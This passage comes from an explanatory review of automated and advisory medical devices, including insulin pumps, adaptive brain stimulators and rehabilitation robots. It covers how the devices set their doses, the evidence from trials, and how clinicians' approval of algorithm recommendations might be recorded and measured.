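The algorithm has to keep track of earlier doses, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the glucose reading is 12 millimoles per litre, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 3. The patient needs 2 units, but if 1.5 units from an earlier dose have yet to take effect, only 0.5 more are needed. A system that ignored the earlier dose would give the full 2 units, and glucose could fall dangerously low an hour or two later. If the clinician has capped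 each automatic dose at 0.3 units, the pump gives 0.3 and recalculates after the next reading.

Real algorithms are more elaborate but depend on similar numbers. The clinician and patient usually choose a target, a maximum dose or rate, and estimates of how strongly the patient responds to insulin. DreaMed Advisor, the program in the ADVICE4U trial, recommends changes to pump settings like these. A clinic could therefore use an advisory system every few weeks to adjust the settings of a pump that acts by itself every few minutes.

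Most automated insulin systems cannot manage meals alone. Insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, while bread or juice can raise glucose within minutes, so an algorithm that responds only after glucose rises will act too late. The user therefore tells the system about the meal, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate, and the system calculates a dose for the user to confirm. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. The system is automatic for background insulin but advisory for meals, when the patient or a parent approves the dose.

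The evidence that automated insulin delivery improves glucose control is strong. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled 10 randomized trials with 786 participants that compared it with conventional insulin treatment. Participants with automated delivery had glucose in the normal range for 22 percentage points more of the time, or over five more hours a day. The lower end of the confidence interval was 17 points, or about four hours.

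Some systems do not require users to announce meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a narrative review, describes a trial of one fully automatic system, CamAPS HX, in 26 adults on dialysis. Each participant spent 20 days with the system and 20 days with conventional insulin treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre for 52.8 percent of the time with CamAPS HX and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. Very low glucose was rare in both periods. One participant had a severe low-glucose episode during the automatic period, while the algorithm was not running.

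Participants used about the same total amount of insulin in both periods. The improvement therefore seems to have come from better timing, as one would hope from a system that can change the dose day and night. But the automatic system also used an especially fast-acting insulin, and during conventional treatment the participants wore a glucose sensor whose readings they could not see. Some of the 15-point gain might have come from the faster insulin or from being able to see the readings.

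### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. In Parkinson's disease, it can reduce stiffness, slowness and tremor. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current all day, although symptoms come and go as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity through the electrodes. It usually tracks beta activity, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when stiffness and slowness are worse.

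The clinician chooses thresholds for this signal and limits for the current. Suppose a patient needs at least 2.0 milliamps for adequate relief and has slurred speech above 3.0. The clinician makes these the limits and sets the two signal thresholds at 20 and 30, in arbitrary units. The stimulator is delivering 2.5 milliamps.

| Beta signal | Position | What the stimulator does | Current if the signal stays there |
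|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Above both thresholds | Raises the current gradually | 3.0 mA, the upper limit |
| 25 | Between the thresholds | Holds the current | 2.5 mA |
| 14 | Below both thresholds | Lowers the current gradually | 2.0 mA, the lower limit |

As a dose of medication wears off, the signal might climb to 36 and the current would start to rise. If the signal is back down to 25 when the current reaches 2.8 milliamps, the current stays at 2.8. When the next tablet takes effect and the signal falls to 14, the current gradually decreases towards 2.0. The current can therefore be 2.5 milliamps in the morning and 2.8 in the afternoon, even though the signal is 25 both times. The gap between the thresholds keeps the current from changing with every small fluctuation in the signal.

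The dual-threshold mode holds the current steady while the signal is between the two thresholds, and typically changes it over minutes. In a single-threshold mode, the current rises toward its upper limit whenever the signal is above the threshold and falls toward its lower limit whenever the signal is below it. This mode can react within a fraction of a second, fast enough to respond to individual bursts of beta activity.

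In either mode, the current cannot leave the range of 2.0 to 3.0 milliamps, even if the signal is misleading. Poorly chosen thresholds can still keep the stimulator from adjusting the current as intended. If the clinician set them at 5 and 10, this patient's signal would almost always be above both, and the stimulator would stay at 3.0 milliamps, like a conventional one set to a higher current.

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* lists the choice of thresholds among the main programming problems, along with interference that makes the device adapt wrongly and the choice of signal. Its eight patients spent two weeks with continuous stimulation and two weeks with dual-threshold adaptive stimulation. As a group, they reported better overall well-being with adaptive stimulation, but only three improved significantly in individual analyses. The patients knew which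 mode they were receiving, which could have influenced their ratings.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the largest test so far, ADAPT-PD. The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe whose condition was stable with continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which, while those who tolerated only one used that one. Participants could then keep an adaptive mode for another 10 months. The comparison with continuous stimulation was neither randomized nor blinded, because everyone had continuous stimulation first and knew when it ended.

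Participants kept diaries of their "on-time", when their symptoms were well controlled, and the researchers counted the on-time hours without troublesome involuntary movements. A participant met the goal if adaptive stimulation reduced these hours by less than two a day. The trial required at least 50 percent of participants to meet the goal. In the dual-threshold mode 91 percent of 40 participants met it, and in the single-threshold mode 79 percent of 35 did.

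These percentages are less impressive than they look because a patient could lose an hour and three-quarters of good time every day and still meet the goal. The researchers also added the two-hour threshold after the fact. Exploratory analyses suggested that good time increased in the dual-threshold mode, but confirming this would require a trial designed to test it.

The percentages also exclude the 33.8 percent of participants who could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or whose brain signal was too poor, according to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review of the obstacles to clinical use. Of all 68 people enrolled, a little over half met the goal in the dual-threshold mode. Still, 43 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for the long follow-up, which suggests that many found it at least as good as what they had before. ADAPT-PD supports offering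 the adaptive modes to patients with a usable signal, but it doesn't show that they are better than a well-chosen fixed current.

*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes work in Helen Bronte-Stewart's laboratory on patients whose feet seem to freeze to the floor as they walk. The stimulator adjusted its output according to the length of each burst of beta activity, because bursts last longer during freezing. Walking improved about as much as it did with continuous stimulation.

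### Automation compared with ordinary care

These trials can't settle whether a device should wait for a clinician's approval, because they all compared an automatic system with ordinary care. In ACTiVE, staff in the conventional group chose the settings under a protocol, without advice from the INTELLiVENT-ASV algorithm. In ADAPT-PD, the comparison treatment used a fixed current. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared automated delivery with injections, so the groups differed in equipment as well as automation.

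In each case, an algorithm calculated the treatment and nobody had to approve the result, so at least two things changed together. If patients did better, the algorithm might account for all of the improvement, and a version that only advised clinicians might have worked just as well. A finding of no difference, as in ACTiVE, is just as hard to interpret, because clinicians' approval might have added nothing or a good algorithm might have made up for the lack of approval.

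*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* pooled five randomized trials, with 176 patients in total, of systems that automatically adjust drugs that raise blood pressure. The systems kept blood pressure within the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time than clinicians who adjusted the drugs by hand. This comparison doesn't show how clinicians would have done with the algorithm's advice.

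Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomized 180 surgical patients in China to automatic or manual control of the anaesthetic propofol. In the manual group, which the title calls "open-loop", anaesthetists chose each new target concentration themselves, using a monitor that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves, so the trial did not test an advisory system. The automatic system kept patients at the right depth 84 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the anaesthetists. Patients in both groups had their breathing tubes out about nine minutes after the drugs stopped.

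*Computer assisted Individualized Hemodynamic* reports a trial in which one group of surgical patients had an automatic system for a blood pressure drug and an advisory system for fluids. In the other group, clinicians applied the same treatment strategy by hand. The computer-assisted group spent less time with low blood pressure. With 38 patients and both systems in one group, the trial could not separate the effect of automatic adjustment from that of advice.

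### Approval against automatic action

A direct test would give both groups the same algorithm, sensors and limits. A clinician would approve each change in one group, and the device would make changes without approval in the other. No trial in patients seems to have done this in ventilation, anaesthesia or fluid therapy, and none of the insulin and brain stimulation trials above did.

*Closed-Loop and Decision-Assist Guided Fluid Therapy of Human Hemorrhage* (Hundeshagen, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment with seven healthy volunteers. The researchers took blood from each volunteer on three visits and replaced the lost volume with fluid by a different method each time, in random order. One method used a standard amount calculated from body weight. In the second, a computer advised on the fluid and a person gave it. In the third, the computer controlled the fluid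 directly.

All three methods brought blood pressure to the target within an hour. The standard method used 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, the advisory system an average of 5.6 and the automatic system 4.2. Both computer methods therefore avoided much unnecessary fluid, and most of the reduction remained even when a person had to act on the advice. With seven people, the difference between 5.6 and 4.2 could easily be due to chance. Hundeshagen and colleagues also don't state in their abstract that the two systems ran the same algorithm, so even a clear difference might not have been due to the need for approval. Healthy volunteers are also an easy test for these systems. Avital and colleagues, who discuss this experiment in their review of fluid systems, note that ethics limits how much physical stress researchers can put volunteers under.

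A direct test is difficult partly because some automatic systems adjust treatment so often. The system in the propofol trial changed its target about 32 times an hour, while the anaesthetists made about 7 changes an hour. An anaesthetist who had to approve every automatic change would have little time for other work. Researchers could ask for approval less often, but then the two groups would differ in how quickly treatment changed as well as in who approved it. A fair comparison is easier when the algorithm makes changes less often. The hospital system iNCDSS recommends insulin once a day, so a trial could send its doses to a physician for review in one group and straight to the nurse in the other.

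*A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence of how often clinicians would reject an automatic system's decisions. The system was built to give fluid automatically during abdominal surgery, but in this study a senior anaesthetist checked each dose first. The anaesthetists accepted 165 of 205 doses, or 80 percent. The researchers had wanted at least 95 percent acceptance for nearly every patient, and they stopped the study after 19 patients because acceptance was below that level for 8 of them.

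In 26 of the 40 refusals, the measurements were unreliable because the patient's heart rhythm had become irregular, the pressure signal was poor, or the surgery was disturbing the monitor. An automatic version would have given fluid based on those readings unless its software could recognize the fault. In the other 14, the anaesthetist judged from valid data that the patient didn't need fluid. It is harder to know whether those refusals were right because, as Gricourt and colleagues point out, physicians correctly predict whether a patient will respond to fluid only about half the time.

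## Rehabilitation robots and therapy games

Recovering movement after a stroke depends on the patient trying to move, so a rehabilitation robot has to leave part of the work to them, as a ventilator does during weaning. If the robot keeps the patient's hand on course by pushing it, the patient might get little out of the session. An insulin pump, by contrast, has done its job if the patient's glucose stays in range, even if the patient was asleep.

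### How help can reduce effort

Early rehabilitation robots often used strong motors to move the limb along a fixed path, whatever the patient did. Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, write that patients often got used to this help and made less effort. They also describe a robot that pulls the leg up at every step. The patient may adapt to the pull, and when it stops, the foot may rise less than before. During the session, the sensors would record high steps, so a controller that measured success by step height would keep pulling.

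Giving no help also has drawbacks. Someone with a very weak arm may not manage a single complete reach, and fatigue or pain can cut practice short. Physical support allows many more repetitions. Engineers therefore often have the robot adjust its help to the minimum the patient needs to complete the movement, which they call assist-as-needed control.

### Assist-as-needed control

One simple rule recalculates the help after every attempt:

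next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The error is how far the patient's hand ended up from the target. The gain, g, is how much help the robot adds for each centimetre of error. The forgetting factor, f, is slightly below 1, so the robot drops a fraction of its help each time. Suppose f is 0.9, g is 0.5 newtons per centimetre, and the robot starts with 20 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a two-kilogram weight. The patient reaches the target twice and then misses by 6 centimetres.

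| Attempt | Assistance | Error | Assistance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 N | 0 cm | 0.9 × 20.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 18.0 N |
| 2 | 18.0 N | 0 cm | 0.9 × 18.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 16.2 N |
| 3 | 16.2 N | 6 cm | 0.9 × 16.2 + 0.5 × 6 = 17.6 N |

Without forgetting (f = 1), the help would have stayed at 20 newtons for the first three attempts and then risen to 23. It could never decrease, so one bad day would permanently leave the patient with extra help. With f at 0.9, the help halves after about seven perfect attempts. With f at 0.99, halving it would take about 69 perfect attempts.

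Under this rule, the patient also never settles at zero error while the robot is still helping. Assistance stays constant only when the amount forgotten equals the amount added, which happens when assistance = g × error ÷ (1 − f). With these numbers, that is 5 newtons for each centimetre, so a patient who needs 15 newtons of help will keep missing by about 3 centimetres. This lasting error is intended in therapy because it leaves the patient something to correct, though it would be a defect in a fluid or blood pressure controller.

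The rule can't distinguish a patient who is too weak from one who has stopped trying, so if both miss by 6 centimetres, both get more help. If the misses continue, the help climbs towards 30 newtons, so slacking is still rewarded, though less than with a robot that did everything. A therapist can limit this by capping the help at, say, 25 newtons, and can also choose f and g.

In *Intelligent Robot-Aided, Task-Oriented Physiotherapy Method for Upper Limb Rehabilitation*, Falkowski, Jeznach and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate form of assist-as-needed control on an arm exoskeleton, a powered frame strapped to the limb. Besides deviations from the path, its software checks for functional errors and for compensations, such as hitching up the shoulder to raise a weak arm. In a single session, 34 adults with heart, neurological or orthopaedic conditions did six everyday tasks, including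 answering a phone and pouring a drink. They did each task with the adaptive software, with the exoskeleton's response held constant, and with a physiotherapist guiding the arm.

Recorded muscle activity was at least as high with the adaptive software as with the constant setting, even though the adaptive software gave patients more control over the movement. Activity was also higher than with the physiotherapist, but that comparison is harder to interpret because moving inside an exoskeleton may itself require more muscle activity. One session isn't enough to tell whether either difference helps patients recover.

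### Learning settings from therapists

A rule that uses only the error leaves out most of what a therapist notices, such as signs of discomfort or early fatigue. Several research groups have tried to build some of that judgement into the robot by recording what therapists do and training software to imitate it.

Molle, Tamantini and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning of Physiotherapists in Adapting Robot Control Parameter*, recorded ten patients after shoulder surgery or injury, each with a different physiotherapist. The patient held the end of a robot arm and reached for nine targets in turn, and repeated this cycle nine times. The robot kept the hand inside a virtual tunnel around the correct path. Between cycles, the physiotherapist could stiffen the tunnel walls, soften them or leave them unchanged. A hand 1 centimetre off the path met a force of about 1 newton on the lowest of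 the three stiffness settings, about 5 newtons on the middle one and about 10 on the highest.

The software learned to predict the physiotherapist's choice from 11 measurements, including the force on the robot, the distance from the path, heart rate, breathing rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. For each patient, Molle and colleagues trained the software on data from the other nine patients, then compared its choices with those of the physiotherapist who had been present.

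They also tested an established automatic rule, which uses only the mechanical power of the patient's movements. The rule reduces the help if power rises by more than 10 percent from one cycle to the next, increases it if power falls by more than 10 percent, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its choices had almost no relation to the physiotherapists' (an average correlation of −0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement in direction and 0 none), while the imitating software reached 0.56. One possible reason for the rule's low correlation is that stiffer tunnel walls push harder on the hand, which can raise the measured power. The rule would then withdraw help that the physiotherapist had just added.

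The difference in correlation was statistically significant. The software also scored 15 percentage points higher on a measure of how often it picked exactly the right action, but this varied so much between patients that it could have been chance (p = 0.08). The 1,436 recorded movements represent only about 80 decisions, because each of the ten physiotherapists made eight. Every patient also had a different physiotherapist, and therapists differ in how they set the same robot, so the software could only learn a mix of their habits.

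In the planned design, the software would adjust the stiffness automatically, and the physiotherapist could override it at any time. Molle and colleagues have not yet tried this with patients; their comparison used recordings. They also suggest using the software to advise less experienced therapists. In both uses, the software aims to match a physiotherapist's choices, and nobody measured whether those choices were best for the patient.

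In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the therapist teaches the software by pushing on a robot arm instead of pressing a button. The patient and the therapist each hold a robot arm, and the therapist's robot replays the patient's movements. If the therapist pushes against the replay with more than 10 newtons, the software marks that point on the path. In the next round, the patient's robot bends its path towards the correct movement around the marked points and elsewhere follows the patient's own way of moving. After ten rounds, the software had learned to place the marks without the therapist.

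This teaches the robot where on the path to help, which a choice among three stiffness levels cannot do. So far, only two able-bodied members of the laboratory have tried it, one playing the therapist and the other playing a patient with an elastic band holding back the arm. An elastic band resists the same way every time, unlike a tired or stiff arm. The learned marks still worked with a stronger band, but the software has to learn each exercise separately.

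For walking therapy, *Learning Therapist Policy from Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction* (2026) used recordings from an earlier study in which a therapist and eight stroke patients wore virtually connected exoskeletons. The researchers used these recordings to build a "Synthetic Therapist" that predicts the therapist's response from the last few moments of the patient's movement. They aim to spare the therapist from wearing the second exoskeleton.

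Hasson and colleagues raise a possible drawback of this kind of imitation. A human therapist never assists two steps in exactly the same way, and that variation may stop patients from adapting to the help. A model that always gives the same response to the same movement would remove that variation, even if it had learned the therapist's average behaviour perfectly. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how much variation is good for patients, and that too much could do harm. Therapists who control the force from moment to moment can also lose concentration and push against a movement they meant to help.

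### A planner for therapy games

Choosing an exercise is a slower decision, so a therapist has time to approve it. Gesture Therapy is a set of video games for arm training after stroke, which the patient plays by moving a pressure-sensing handgrip tracked by a camera. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that recommends the next game at the end of a session.

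The seven games fall into four categories that follow the usual order of recovery, from large arm movements to fine hand control. The first category has three reaching games. Kitchen has slow targets and no obstacles, Grill is faster, and Library adds obstacles. Garage trains rotation of the arm and wrist. Stable combines a simple lift with squeezing and releasing the grip. Pond and Archery, in the last category, require broad arm movements and careful grip pressure at the same time.

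The planner first checks whether the patient's way of moving has changed, which computer scientists call concept drift. A Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, represents how the patient's speed, acceleration, range and straightness of movement usually go together. For each window of 50 samples, the software uses the network to predict the other measurements from two of them. It then moves the window by 12 samples and repeats the test. If the predictions match the real values less than 80 percent of the time over consecutive windows, the software reports a change.

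It then builds a new network from the recent data and compares it with the old one. If the same measurements still depend on each other, the patient is probably making the same movement faster or more smoothly, or more slowly because of fatigue. If the connections have changed, the patient may be moving in a new way. That could be a sign of recovery, for example when someone who used to swing the arm by momentum begins to control it, or a compensation that a therapist would want to discourage.

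This distinction would be valuable, but the planner doesn't use it when choosing a game. Its description of the patient, called the state, has only five parts: the current game, its difficulty, the quality of movement, the success rate and the trend. Difficulty, quality of movement and success rate are each rated low, medium or high, and the trend is improving, stable or worsening. A patient who scores better by leaning the whole body towards the target could therefore get the same recommendation as one whose arm has recovered.

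The detector may also be too sensitive. In recordings from real players, the network's predictions matched the measurements only 64 percent of the time on average. The paper's wording suggests that this is the same measure that triggers the alarm when it falls below 80 percent. If so, the software would report a change almost constantly.

The planner uses the state to pick one of four actions. It can keep the current game, in which case the software adjusts the level automatically. It can also switch to another game in the same category, move up to the easiest game of the next category, or move back to the hardest game of the previous one.

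### How the planner weighs its options

The planner learned which action to recommend by running through thousands of courses of therapy with a simulated patient and receiving points for the outcomes. A physiotherapist ranked the possible outcomes by clinical importance, and the researchers chose point values that kept this ranking.

| Result of the next session | Points |
|---|---|
| The trend is improving | +50 |
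| Success is high | +20 |
| Success is high at medium difficulty | a further +10 |
| The trend is stable and success is not high | −20 |
| The trend is worsening | −75 |
| Success is low at high difficulty (overload) | −150 |

The simulated patient's results follow fixed odds that depend on the change in difficulty. The table below shows a patient with medium success at medium difficulty. Its last column adds up the points for each result and averages these totals, weighted by the odds of each result. In the simulator, the trend improves when success rises and worsens when it falls.

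| Next difficulty | Chance of low, medium and high success | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50%, 40%, 10% | −113.5 |
| Medium | 20%, 60%, 20% | −11 |
| Low | 10%, 40%, 50% | +19.5 |

The harder option has a one in ten chance of going very well, but the overload penalty gives it a very low value. If only the next session counted, the planner would make the task easier. But it also counts later sessions, each worth 10 percent less than the one before, so an easy session now has less value if it doesn't improve later ones.

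The software builds up its estimates gradually, by a method called Q-learning. Suppose an action's estimated value is 10 points. The software tries the action, earns 50 points, and reaches a state where the best next action has an estimated value of 20. This trial gives the first action a value of 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68, so the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 10 to 68, to 15.8. The simulation repeated this over 20,000 courses of 30 sessions. With patients, the learning stops and the planner always recommends the action with the highest estimated value.

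In the simulator, the finished planner averaged 3.9 points per course, compared with −330 for always keeping the same game and −1,214 for a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. Its higher score was expected because it had trained on the same simulated patient and points. The results show that the learning worked, but they apply to real patients only if the simulator's odds are right for them. Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that stroke survivors may improve more slowly and tire sooner, in which case the planner could push them too fast.

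Another problem is that the software calculates the trend from movement data with real players, whereas in training the trend came from the success rate. The two measures can differ, for instance when a player scores more points with clumsier movements. This matters because the trend influences the recommendation more than the quality of movement does. Changing only the trend altered the planner's choice in 44 of 63 situations, while changing only the quality of movement altered it in 17.

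### One physiotherapist and 72 cases

No patient has yet followed the planner's advice. Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues recorded 36 sessions over four weeks, 12 from each of three healthy adults aged 46, 55 and 56. The games followed a fixed schedule, so the planner did not affect which games they played. The researchers then generated 36 more sessions from the statistical patterns in the real ones.

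A physiotherapist with experience of Gesture Therapy reviewed all 72 cases. For the real sessions, the physiotherapist watched a video and knew the player's profile, the game and its difficulty. For the generated cases, which had no video, the physiotherapist read the values in the planner's description of the patient. Each time, the physiotherapist chose one of the four actions before seeing the planner's recommendation, then said whether they agreed with it. They agreed in 63 cases, or 87.5 percent.

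Asking for the physiotherapist's choice first was a good precaution against automation bias. But it is unclear from the paper whether the two choices matched in the 63 cases or the physiotherapist accepted the recommendation after seeing it. If the latter, the precaution loses much of its value. The paper also gives no separate figures for the real and generated sessions. Agreement should be easier in the generated ones, where both choices were based on the same few values.

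The same physiotherapist had helped to set the points, so the planner partly reflected this person's priorities. Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the result. A physiotherapist who worried less about overload and more about boredom might have agreed less often.

Chance in the training also affects the planner's recommendations. When the researchers trained it several times with different random numbers, two versions recommended different actions in 18 percent of states. Changing the simulated patient's odds by up to 15 percentage points had about the same effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the planner doesn't depend much on the exact odds, but it could also mean that the training is rather unstable. A patient in one of those states would get different therapy depending on which version the clinic installed, with no clinical reason for the difference.

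Averaged over ten trained versions, the planner also recommended a different category after about 25 of the 36 real sessions and the same game after fewer than 6. The fixed schedule may explain some of this, because it sometimes put players in games that didn't suit them. In ordinary use, though, a patient who changes category after two sessions in three may not get enough practice at anything.

Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues propose starting in the clinic, where a therapist would accept or override each of the planner's recommendations. These responses would help refine the planner, and patients could later use it at home without approval for every change. The paper doesn't specify how well the planner would have to perform before patients could use it this way.

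At home, the one-category limit would protect patients less than it seems to, because it restricts each decision but not the total change over several decisions. At three sessions a week, as in the study, a patient could go from the first category to the last in about a week. If the therapist checks in weekly, as in the home stroke programme described earlier, this could all happen between two checks. A second limit, such as one move up per week without approval, would prevent this. It would be similar to the caps on total dose that the FDA suggests for automatic drug delivery.

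### Li-Walk and advice without write access

Calabrò, Crespantini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Therapist-Supervised Robotic Gait-Training Platform with Phase-Synchronized Infrared Thermal Biofeedback*, take a stricter approach to approval. They describe Li-Walk, a prototype walking trainer from the Italian company Pandhora. It combines a treadmill, a harness that carries part of the patient's weight, and an exoskeleton that moves the hips and knees. An advice module suggests changes to settings such as speed, weight support and the amount of guidance.

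The Li-Walk module has no write access, so it cannot change treatment settings. The physiotherapist can accept, modify or ignore each suggestion and has to make any change on the controls. An engineer would have to rebuild part of the system to remove this approval step, whereas Gesture Therapy's developers plan to relax their approval requirement.

The advice itself is at a much earlier stage than the Gesture Therapy planner. Rules keep suggestions within limits the therapist has chosen, and the module is supposed to find similar past patients and draw on their sessions. But its database contains no group of real patients yet, and the developers haven't defined what makes two patients similar. Calabrò and colleagues, one of whom works for the manufacturer, report no tests on people. They note that a suggestion could be within every limit and still be wrong for a patient's particular impairment,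 which leaves the therapist as the only safeguard.

An audit log of the module's suggestions is planned but doesn't exist yet. Without it, nobody can calculate how often therapists agree with the suggestions or find out whether a bad session followed the module's advice or the therapist's own decision.

Parts of Li-Walk also act without approval. When a hip sensor detects force as the leg pushes back, a heat lamp on that side warms the leg as a signal to the patient. The machine has no temperature sensors, and the developers have not yet confirmed that the lamps turn off when the machine stops. Since strokes often reduce feeling in the skin, a patient might not notice a burn. Calabrò and colleagues propose excluding people with impaired sensation for now and write that a therapist's supervision is no substitute for a temperature cut-off.

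If the therapist doesn't respond to a suggestion, the setting doesn't change. The machine stops if the therapist doesn't periodically confirm that they are present. The lamps run without waiting for a response, so of the three functions, theirs most needs an engineered limit.

### Therapy robots at home

The case for letting a robot adjust therapy by itself is strongest when no therapist is in the room. Lambercy, Lehner and colleagues (2021), in *Neurorehabilitation From a Distance*, argue that stroke patients get too little therapy because most of it requires a therapist's presence, and that simple robots could let patients do more at home. In their plan, patients first learn to use the robots in the clinic, where a therapist chooses suitable devices and plans an exercise programme. At home, software adapts the programme as the patient progresses and sends reports to the therapist.

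The software should also detect when a patient uses the robot less, performs worse, or moves in ways that suggest pain or rising muscle stiffness. If a movement is severely abnormal, the robot should start a safety procedure and alert the clinic, which can then arrange a consultation. Clinicians would review changes after they are made, and an alarm would notify them of urgent cases. This requires software that can recognize a bad movement without anyone watching, and a clinic with staff free to respond.

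*Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation Gym for at-home Training (TARGeT) for stroke survivors* is the protocol for a home study of three devices: H-Man for the shoulder and elbow, ReHandyBot for the forearm and hand, and MyoGuide for the wrist and hand. All three automatically adjust the difficulty of their exercises to the user's performance. The study will look at safety, usability, clinical benefit and cost, but the protocol contains no results.

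The studies with results mostly address other questions. In *Feasibility of post-stroke hand rehabilitation supported by a soft robotic hand orthosis*, eight people with long-standing effects of stroke trained with a wearable robot that helps the hand. They averaged 809 assisted repetitions in total over nine sessions with occupational therapists in three weeks, then took the device home for two weeks of unsupervised training. The researchers measured how much people trained, whether they kept to the programme and how usable they found the device. These measures test whether patients can manage a robot alone, which has to come first, but they can't show whether software can choose the right difficulty for them.

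The review *Network-oriented neurorehabilitation after stroke* describes a robot for exercises that train perception and thinking together with movement. In a randomized trial with 32 stroke patients at a Swiss clinic, therapy with this robot was no worse than conventional therapy. The review suggests that patients could also use the robot unsupervised in their spare time, since these exercises take longer than a short hospital stay allows. This extra practice is a modest first use for an automatic system, because a badly chosen exercise would waste some spare time but wouldn't replace a session with a therapist.

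Home robots could also make better use of the change detector in Gesture Therapy. The planner doesn't account for whether a patient has improved an old movement or adopted a new one, but a therapist who can't see the patient would want to know. The software could keep adjusting the difficulty when the movement is the same, and alert the therapist to review a video when it is different. The researchers would first have to test the detector on stroke patients and make sure it doesn't send an alert after every session.

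## Recording and measuring agreement, disagreement and uncertainty

Physicians adopted 98.9 percent of the insulin doses that iNCDSS recommended, staff in the first Beacon trial followed 88 percent of its ventilator advice, and a physiotherapist agreed with the Gesture Therapy planner in 87.5 percent of cases. These percentages measure different things. The iNCDSS physicians confirmed or changed each dose. The Beacon researchers used later ventilator settings to infer whether staff had followed the advice, and the physiotherapist judged recommendations that no patient was following. To compare such systems fairly, researchers need a full record of each recommendation and a rule, set in advance, for counting responses.

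### What a record should contain

Suppose an advisory system recommends lowering a ventilator's oxygen fraction from 50 to 45 percent, and the nurse lowers it to 48 percent. The example below, with invented entries, shows what a useful record might look like.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Oxygen saturation 97% at 14:02, last blood sample at 09:30 |
| Software version | 3.2 |
| Recommendation | Lower the oxygen fraction from 50% to 45% |
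| Algorithm's stated confidence | 80% chance that saturation stays above 92% |
| Who saw it, and when | Nurse A, 14:05 |
| Response | Modified (the other options are accepted, rejected, unsure and unanswered) |
| Clinician's confidence | Fairly sure |
| Reason | Staff are about to turn the patient |
| Setting applied | 48% at 14:07 |
| Outcome | Saturation 95% at 14:30 |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording each run of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal artifacts (working data such as uncertainty estimates), the outputs for people to read, the outcomes, and user feedback. The first message enters the log when the model starts and later messages add the rest, so a recommendation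 leaves a record even if nobody responds to it.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. It logged warnings of organ failure in Bern, warnings of worsening tetanus in Ho Chi Minh City, reports on sepsis care in San Diego and predictions of missed appointments in New York. None of the systems it logged adjusted a treatment setting, and MedLog has no separate field for the setting applied. A therapy device could record the setting under outcomes, which include whether a patient received a suggested therapy.

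The Bern pilot shows why the log needs to record the age of each input. Its warning model, BEACON (unrelated to the Beacon ventilator system), estimates every five minutes the risk that a patient's circulation or breathing will fail, partly from blood tests such as lactate. Among patients whose circulation did fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model seems to have treated a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors weren't worried. The falling risk might have reassured a doctor, and nobody could have explained it later from a log without the test times.

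The log also has to show which outputs reached a person. In Bern, 16.5 percent of alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms. The model still generates them, and a log of its output alone would make it look as if doctors were ignoring them. MedLog's user field doesn't solve this by itself, because it identifies who or what started the model, which may be a scheduled program. Noori and colleagues also note that linking a record to one clinician is harder in a hospital, where a team shares the work, than in an outpatient clinic.

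### Stated and inferred responses

A clinician can respond to a recommendation explicitly by pressing "accept" or "reject", or researchers can infer the response from what happened to the settings afterwards. MedLog records explicit responses under user feedback and later actions under outcomes. Under outcomes, it can also record how strong the evidence is that the recommendation led to the action.

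Inferring agreement from clinicians' actions takes none of their time, but it can overstate the algorithm's influence. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74 percent of the circulatory alarms that the researchers analysed, but the figure was 60 percent for other periods in the same patients' stays. Noori and colleagues point out that even the 14-point difference may not be due to the alarms, because the doctor and the algorithm could have detected the same deterioration independently.

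Stated responses can be wrong too. If a system only advises, someone can press "accept" to clear the screen, then forget to change the setting or change it to something else. The log should therefore contain both the response and the setting applied. If they don't match, a reviewer can ask why, but shouldn't quietly replace one with the other.

### Why "unsure" needs its own category

A device's setting can stay the same because the clinician rejected a recommendation, was unsure about it or never saw it, and each case calls for a different next step. After a rejection, the developer may want to check the algorithm. An unsure clinician may need another measurement or a colleague's opinion. Several unanswered recommendations in a row may mean that the alerts don't work or the ward is short of staff.

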